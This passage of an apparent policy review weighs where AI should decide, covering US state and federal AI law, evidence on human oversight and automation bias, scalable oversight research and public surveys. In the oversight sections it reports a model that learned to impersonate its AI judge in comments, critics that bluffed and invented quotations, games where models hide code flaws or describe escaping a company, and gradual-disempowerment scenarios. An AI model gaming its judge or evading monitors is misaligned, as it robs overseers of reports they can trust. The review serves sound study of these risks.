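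The complaint about fifty sets of rules is also stronger against laws on how AI is built than against laws on how it is used. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so it can't easily comply when states require conflicting designs. Rules about use are easier to follow state by state, because a company can switch off a therapy app only in Illinois. Doctors work under similar limits, since they may practise only where they have a licence.

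Several of the federal proposals would leave states a good deal of authority over domains. The table compares four of them, using the order itself and, for the rest, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation the order asked for (December 2025) | Those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" policy | Child safety, most rules on data centres, and the state's own use of AI |
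| FTC's proposed statement (July 2026) | Laws like Colorado's AI Act, where they conflict with federal regulation | Laws that don't conflict |
| FRONTIER Act, original version | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing |
| FRONTIER Act, version of November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Laws that protect people more |

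Under the first of these, a state could still forbid its own welfare agency from using AI to score claimants. Limits on private use, such as a ban on AI therapy, are less secure because the order does not define "onerous".

So far the effort has put pressure on states without overriding their laws. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline and had still not published its list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In April the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order had criticised by name. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving notice. Other states kept legislating, but Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that they had moved from broad laws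 to narrower ones on matters such as children's chatbots and AI at work.

By late November no statute or court ruling had given the administration what it wanted, and the Democrats were about to take over the House of Representatives. In early December three bills on the most advanced AI were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency require human oversight in AI development. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research, which would be a federal limit on where AI may be used.

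### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

If better performance justifies letting AI into one field, it may eventually justify letting AI into all of them. The heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about roughly this question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reasoned that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills's sources were people familiar with internal discussions, so the report doesn't establish how many employees think this.

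Mills also quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is a principled limit on the argument that AI should decide wherever it performs better.

Rivals had already begun to criticise the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said earlier that month that curing cancer but losing "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at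 OpenAI, had told a Harvard audience in October that much of the industry expected AI to take over the running of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported him saying that they held this view because they thought the takeover was inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called the first "a terrible idea" and wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes however efficient it became. His view of the second was mixed, but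 he thought more autonomy was often desirable and would save many lives. Castro (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for a cancer drug, which regulators and patients can still refuse, but less well for public decisions. An AI that handles a benefit claim from application to payment completes a task but also exercises the state's power over the claimant, as would an AI that sentenced offenders. Amodei could reply that AI governs whenever its decision binds someone who can't refuse it, a rule that would forbid AI sentencing. Even then, many separate tasks could add up to something like government if officials came to rely on AI for the analysis behind every choice.

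He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman were more specific, calling in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would apply to the AI itself and leave open which fields it may enter. Amodei had again accepted that AI research done by AI might need limits, but he did not specify in his post where he would set them.

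## How well people and scalable oversight methods catch AI errors

The four views disagree partly about the factual question of how often someone who checks an AI's decision notices when it is wrong. An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overruling a right one. A caseworker who rejected half of an AI's flags at random would overrule it often but catch its errors only by luck, so the number of times people overrule an AI is a poor measure of how well they oversee it.

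### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an online experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

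Each professional chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic counted for or against an applicant.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The generic AI's bias affected their choices even though they often disagreed with it. Even when either AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

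The professionals in the experiment earned more if the people they chose did well, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely, so they had a financial incentive to accept discriminatory advice. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether people can recognise bias, but a fairly realistic test of how they respond to it at work. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. However, only a few euros were at stake, and nobody lost a real job or loan.

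Fairness is also hard to test because people disagree about what it requires. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the overseer of a hiring system must accept its provider's interpretation of fairness. If the right outcome is unclear, it is hard to prove that automation bias led the overseer away from it. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

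### When a reviewer makes the AI worse

Experiments on accuracy avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answers. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of the two alone. Combinations did worse on decisions than on creating content. They tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI.

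As an AI improves, reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it, even if they remain just as good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right. A doctor who corrects five of its ten mistakes but changes six of its right answers to wrong ones brings the total down to 89. If she corrects half the mistakes, she can change no more than about one right answer in 18 to a wrong one without lowering the total. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit is about one in 200.

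*Human oversight of AI*, a review article in In-Mind, similarly concludes that where AI is better than people, human involvement tends to make its decisions less accurate. But average accuracy doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more minor errors if its doctors prevented the fatal ones. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined are also older than today's models.

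### Child welfare staff and bail judges

A technical fault in Allegheny County's child welfare algorithm made it possible to study whether staff caught its errors in their daily work. The fault made the software miscalculate some of the data behind its scores, which run from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They probably noticed the errors because they also had information from the caller and the family's records.

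The study is good evidence that officials can catch some errors in real cases. But a score counted as correct if the model would have produced it from the right data, so the study shows that staff noticed faulty data. This is easier than noticing that a model has misjudged a family from accurate data.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

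Rules that require human oversight usually give every judge the same power to overrule the AI. A court that recorded the results could find out which judges' overrides helped, then train the other judges or ask them to justify their overrides. Most of the policies in Green's survey don't require this kind of check on the people doing the oversight.

### Early tests of debate

Help from AI may make people better at this checking. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did much better than both the assistant alone and their own earlier attempts without it.

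Some of the most encouraging results for debate come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AI debaters argued for different answers to questions about a science-fiction story that they could read but the judge could not. A tool marked quotations that really appeared in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% without help and 78% when a single AI argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, which was wrong half the time.

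More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, whereas a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. This supports the assumption behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judges lacked only access to the story, and could understand the relevant passage once a debater found it. An accurate quotation from a mathematical proof would not be enough for a judge who cannot follow the proof.

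Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, looked for the same benefit in nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but the adviser was a weak baseline because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate reliably beat a judge working alone only when the judge lacked the source text, and giving the judge that text worked better than debate. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all.

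### People judging AI arguments in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people, recruited online, on ten scientific and technological topics they were unlikely to know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true claim and a false one, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, while others questioned a single AI adviser.

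Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no real difference, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's answers in a vote that gave confident people more weight raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

These gains are real but modest. The debate group had only about 90 people, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, and guessing between two claims gives 50%. The group also started unusually low, and people who do worse than chance on a first try will usually improve on a second. An agency could not rely on reviewers who were right 58% of the time, but it could make some use of their confidence by sending the less confident judgements to someone else. Among all participants who had read a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those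 who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

The results for AI judges were mixed, as the table shows.

| Study | Judge | Right without help or before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People who could not read the story | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI model that could not read the story | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% | 58% |
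| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72% | 48% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the one for Gemma is too large to be. Panels of seven AI judges were also no more accurate than panels of three. When the judges were all copies of one model, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Mixing different models reversed this. A company that uses copies of one model to review each other's work should therefore not treat their agreement as strong evidence that the work is correct.

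One explanation for the mixed results is that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Two advisers may also be more useful when they cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative method for resolving disagreements beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, all with weak AI judges.

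### As the gap between overseer and system grows

A method that works when the system is slightly more capable than its overseer may fail when it is much more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer's rating in a game is *O* and the system's is *S*, the overseer's chance of winning is

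chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

The researchers gave each AI model one general rating, based on how people rank its answers, and two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as the system trying to escape oversight. They assumed that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. In noughts and crosses, for example, extra ability doesn't help a player who already makes no mistakes, because two such players always draw.

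The slopes of the lines, which show how much general ability helps each side, matter most. In a game where one model hid a flaw in computer code and another looked for it, general ability helped the model hiding the flaw much more. In debate, it helped the judge but made almost no difference to the debaters. Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system being overseen were 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer.

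| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, while guessing almost never works in the other games. The large gap between Debate's score and the others therefore overstates its advantage.

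These figures assume that people bridge the gap in the best number of steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Smaller gaps are easier to manage, but every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time. Where the system has a big advantage, extra steps mostly add chances to fail, so a single step is best.

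Repetition has a similar effect. If each new generation of AI brought a 10% chance of losing control for good, the chance of keeping control would fall below half after seven generations. Small failure rates matter more for this kind of oversight than for benefit claims, where officials can correct a mistake.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The models deceived because the researchers told them to, and in the wargames they only described an escape to another AI. The hidden flaws only had to get past automated tests and would often have been obvious to people. Stronger models produced working flaws more often but were no better at disguising them. The percentages are therefore a weak forecast for any real system. The finding that success falls as the gap grows is more useful, because it held across four quite different games.

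### Training against an AI judge

Developers often train AI models on another AI's verdicts because human judgements are expensive. The model may then learn to fool the judge instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. In the debate version, the stronger model also learned to argue that its own solutions were wrong. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

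Without a critic, the model learned to impersonate the judge in comments it added to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it approved more solutions even as fewer were correct. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the right answers. Debate, which adds the critic, thus closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

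The gain in accuracy was modest, but how long it lasted matters more than its size. Developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when a model has started to fool its judge, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic could also fool the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every time simply by writing so much. Limiting it to 150 words or fewer solved this but left it less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often believed it. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will usually learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it.

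They also warn that the method may work less well outside mathematics, where there may be no definite answer to separate a sound argument from a persuasive one. Whether two claimants live together as a couple, for example, is partly a matter of judgement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined AI judges on such tasks, including rating the notes that programmers write about their changes. The AI judges did worse than a person doing the same job on nearly every criterion, and neither newer models nor teams of models were consistently better. The paper recommends leaving contested cases to people.

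### What AI companies use

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. The other 2026 results described here don't contradict this, because they all come from experiments. Some companies may use such methods without saying so, since they don't publish everything about how they train and check their models.

The answer also depends on what counts as a protocol. In June 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in ChatGPT's code, and said it was starting to build such models into the work of the people who rate answers for training. These models are similar to the assistants in recursive reward modelling. At Anthropic, according to a post by Boris Cherny that Bodkin and colleagues cite, automatic reviews are among the main safeguards on AI-written code, and people step in only for exceptions.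 Both companies therefore already use AI to check AI, but mostly without the structure that researchers have tested.

People may be checking work less thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code grew while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer may read good code carefully and have nothing to add. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the results, whether or not that person understood the work.

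### Time, expertise, authority and information

Overseers need time, expertise, the authority to overrule the AI, and information that doesn't come from it. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The evidence for giving reviewers enough time comes mostly from situations where they had too little. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias. It also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but managers set targets for how many notices staff issued, and many went out without proper review. Robodebt shows that hurried staff can fail to check decisions properly, but not how much better they would do with more time.

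Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but experts still miss many of them. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Using AI may also stop people from becoming experts. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults in code.

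Overseers can't correct a decision unless they have the authority to change it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Advisers could formally change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Authority alone isn't enough, since the recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had full authority and still didn't correct the bias. Making people answer for their decisions may help them use their authority well. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

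Giving people independent information is the best-supported way to help them catch AI errors. It probably helped Allegheny's staff notice wrong scores, and it seems to have distinguished the best bail judges from the others. In the debates about science-fiction stories, judges could trust quotations because a separate tool had checked them against the text. An AI's own explanation is a poor substitute. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants made worse choices when the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation. A caseworker checking a fraud flag would therefore probably gain more from seeing the bank statement than from reading the model's reasons.

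### Laboratory and workplace

In both experiments and field studies, people often overrule AI without improving its decisions. The recruiters and lenders did so online, and most of the bail judges did so in court, where the consequences were serious. Higher stakes alone don't seem to make people good at choosing which advice to reject.

People in an experiment usually see only what the researchers put on the screen, whereas staff in Allegheny County could also consult a family's records. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well officials with more information catch AI errors.

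These experiments may overestimate people's attention. The AI gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, an error rate no hospital would tolerate. At work, errors are rarer, and an overseer may see nothing wrong for weeks. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. An hour-long experiment can't reproduce that boredom or the pressure from managers that Polish advisers faced.

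There is almost no field evidence on scalable oversight to compare with the experiments. Companies could produce some by testing the checks they already use. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company would instruct an AI to sabotage the company's research, for instance by tampering with an experiment, and see whether its normal checks caught the sabotage.

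## Whether reliable checking would settle where AI belongs

Suppose a perfect checker had cancelled every wrong flag raised by Amsterdam's Smart Check model and added every flag the model missed. Honest applicants would not have faced investigation, and the bias that ended the pilot would have disappeared. Reliable checking would therefore have resolved most complaints about how well the model worked.

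Reliable checking would not settle what counts as a wrong flag. Smart Check looked for applications likely to contain serious errors, and somebody had to decide how serious an error must be before the city investigates. A checker can apply that threshold but can't work it out from the files. Reliable checking also wouldn't satisfy a resident who thinks a city should not score people who ask it for help. The checker has to judge every applicant to tell right flags from wrong ones, and the resident would object to that too.

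### What scalable oversight research covers

Scalable oversight methods address only the oversight of individual decisions, because none of them involves deciding whether AI should do the work. But using these methods in training changes how a whole system behaves, so good results would also be a reason to approve that system.

Two AI systems can debate any question, including whether courts should use AI in sentencing, and a legislator might learn a lot from reading the exchange. But the debate judge's verdict would still be only an opinion, because authority over a domain is a power to bind other people, and judging a debate well doesn't give anyone that power. The research can inform the people who have it.

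### Five employers and one model

Some harms don't show up in any single decision. Suppose five employers screen the same applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a good applicant fails all five screens is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model in the same way, they all reject the same people, and the chance rises to one in ten.

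| For every 100,000 good applicants | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections by each employer | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong rejections by all employers together | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Applicants who pass all five screens | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| Applicants who fail all five screens | 1 | 10,000 |

An auditor who examined any one employer would find the same error rate in both cases. Only someone who compared the employers would notice that every employer had screened out the same 10,000 people. Real hiring lies between the two cases, because human recruiters share prejudices and employers may set up the same model differently.

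A checker that overturned every wrong rejection would prevent this, but rejections that aren't wrong can do the same harm. If 20 people could do a job well and there is one vacancy, 19 of them get a defensible rejection. A model might reasonably mark down long career breaks, and someone who spent four years caring for her father could then come second everywhere she applied.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can make hiring worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own recruiters. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates. The second firm assesses the remaining candidates afresh if the firms judge independently, but takes the next name on the list if they share a ranking. Each firm can gain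 by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two together may hire better people if neither uses it.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined text, image and speech models across 11 datasets. They found that some people were failed by every available model, and that improving individual models rarely reduced their number. Checking each model separately and fixing the problems found would therefore do little for these people.

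A remedy would have to cover the whole labour market. A legislature could limit how many large employers rely on one model, or give applicants the right to be assessed again by another method. Either rule would set terms for using AI in hiring, and someone who reviews individual rejections has no power to set those terms.

### Skills that people stop using

People can also lose the ability to do work that AI has taken over. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied bowel examinations that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to find growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study compared two periods, so something other than the AI may explain part of the fall.

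No check of the AI's output could have revealed this loss of skill, because it appeared only when the AI was switched off. Some lost skills don't matter much. Few people can still do long division quickly, but calculators rarely fail. Losing a skill matters more when the AI might fail, or when the public might one day want to give the work back to people.

The loss can begin before the AI is good enough to do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for training in tasks they expect AI to take over. A student who expects AI to read scans by the time she qualifies may not train as a radiologist, and a hospital short of radiologists then has more reason to buy the AI.

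### Gradual disempowerment

This is a small part of a much larger argument. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI seizing power and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.
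2. If AI replaces most of that work, people lose their wages and with them much of their weight as consumers. A state that gets its money from taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.
3. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, which helps them to replace more workers.
4. In the end, people may be unable to change course, and in the worst case may be unable to afford land, energy or food.

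Each AI system in this scenario could be doing what its designers intended. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call methods for aligning individual systems "not sufficient". They also expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, so competition could weaken the checking itself.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated. People without wages could still have an income if they owned shares in AI companies or received payments from a state that taxes those companies. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this, describing a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Whether that would be a catastrophe seems to depend more on politics than economics. Voters who keep control of the tax system would keep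 a good deal of influence, but shares alone would mainly protect the people who already own them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sympathetic to a version of the story in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, though its author finds this version only possibly plausible. Reliable checking could remove much of the danger if it comes from many AI systems each departing a little from what people want, but would leave the danger in place if it comes from people no longer being needed.

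Deciding domain by domain might not prevent disempowerment either. A legislature could open accounting to AI, then tax advice, then the drafting of policy, with good evidence each time, and still leave people with little influence over the result. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, which would at least make somebody responsible for assessing the combined effect.

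### Occupations that people would protect

Reliable checking would also not address the objections of people who oppose AI on principle, so it matters how many there are. The survey by Simon Friis and James Riley helps answer this because it asked people to imagine an AI that was better than human workers. Each of the 2,357 respondents rated ten occupations drawn at random from the list of 940, for a total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

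With better and cheaper AI, the share of occupations with majority support rose from 30% to 58%, so about 40% of the occupations that lacked majority support at first gained it.

Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain in their seminar slides, *Morally Repugnant AI?*, that Friis and Riley measured objections of principle separately, by asking people how far they agreed with seven statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for each occupation, and called its automation morally repugnant if the score was clearly above the midpoint of 4, allowing for sampling error. About 12% of the 940 occupations (roughly 113) met this test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists clergy (5.91), childcare workers (5.86) and marriage and family therapists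 (5.64) at the high extreme, and file clerks (2.17) at the low extreme.

Administrative law judges scored 5.62, just below therapists. In the United States they decide appeals over social security benefits, among other things, so respondents were protecting much the same kind of decision that the Participation Council in Amsterdam worried about. But athletes scored 5.52, and fear of unjust decisions doesn't explain that score. People apparently protect some work because it would lose its point without a person doing it.

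The 12% is a share of occupations rather than jobs, and there are far more childcare workers than marriage therapists. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so some may have missed the cut-off for lack of data. Roughly another 30% of occupations had neither majority support for automation nor a clearly repugnant score. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) mentions nuclear reactor operators and bakers among the jobs for which better technology was not enough to win support. Some respondents may not have believed in the perfect AI that the survey asked them to imagine, at least for reactor operators.

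These results alone are also a poor basis for law. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people resist automating tend to pay better and to employ more White and female workers. A legislature that closed only those occupations to AI would protect many people who are already doing well, while leaving others, such as file clerks, to compete with software.

### Principle or performance

Other research suggests that principle matters more. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys in which between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of those opponents gave answers typical of moral conviction, such as saying they would still object if the AI proved beneficial.

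The two findings are compatible because Friis and Riley's figures show how many occupations a majority would open to AI, while the moralisation study shows how hard it would be to persuade the minority. If 30% of people oppose AI in some job, most of them on principle, a majority still supports automating it. The moralisation study also found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. Someone who says that an AI judge would make mistakes may not change her mind when it stops making them, so asking people for their reasons probably understates objections of principle.

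In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults about 100 ways to use or treat AI, with each person judging 12. Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons scored lowest for acceptability, at 1.31 out of 7. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 69.6% of the differences in acceptability between uses. Adding whether people found a use dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability raised this to 91.4%. Better checking would mainly reduce the risk, and it might help with accountability if a person did the checking, but it could not make a use seem less unnatural.

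### What people would hand over themselves

People may want one rule for an occupation and a different one for themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. For each task, respondents imagined an AI that could do all of it and chose how much of it they would want the AI to do. They most wanted to hand over travel and communication tasks. They least wanted to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers were that the AI should do nothing.

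The remaining 68% wanted some help from AI with their mental health, although therapists are among the most protected occupations in Friis and Riley's survey. The samples differ, and 62% of Wheeler's respondents had a positive view of AI. But people can consistently want human therapists to keep their jobs and want a chatbot to suggest ways of coping at two in the morning. A legislature that banned AI from therapy could have majority support and still take away something many of the ban's supporters use.

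*Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford study by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), surveyed 1,500 workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers were on average positive about automation, even after the researchers had prompted them to think about losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. In arts, design and media, the figure was 17.1%.

| | Friis and Riley | Shao and colleagues | Wheeler and colleagues |
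|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,357 US adults | 1,500 workers | 289 US adults who had used AI |
| What they judged | Whole occupations | Tasks in their own job | Tasks in their own life and work |
| Main result | Majority support for automating 30% of occupations now and 58% if AI were better and cheaper | Positive towards automating 46% of tasks | 16% of answers wanted no AI and 15% wanted AI to do everything |
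| Most protected | Clergy, childcare, therapy | Arts, design and media | Mental health and emotional support |

About 28% of the workers in the Stanford study expressed worries or negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. The first group objects to AI's performance, and the third mostly to something deeper. The fear of losing a job differs from both because it grows as AI improves, so reliable checking would make it worse.

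Trust was also the best predictor in Wheeler's study. Each one-point increase in trust went with a 0.47-point increase, on a five-point scale, in how much of the task people wanted to hand over. Each one-point increase in worry that life would become less fulfilling lowered that figure by only 0.08 points on average. This suggests that reliability would win over many people, although people who like the idea of handing over a task may also be more likely to trust the AI.

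Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", where AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did, while about 66% asked for help or collaboration. Most people seem to have wanted to take part in the work, which is different from checking it.

### Why the answers may not last

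All three surveys asked about situations that most respondents had not lived through. Riley warns in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening". Respondents lose nothing by telling a researcher that AI can replace travel agents, and the survey did not ask them about automating their own occupations.

Experience with AI may instead make people more willing to accept it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use of AI nearly always found it more acceptable, even when an organisation had probably chosen it for them. But people also try what they already approve of, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects. Shao and colleagues expect workers' preferences to shift as AI improves, and their data date from early 2025, before AI agents could do much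 of what they do now.

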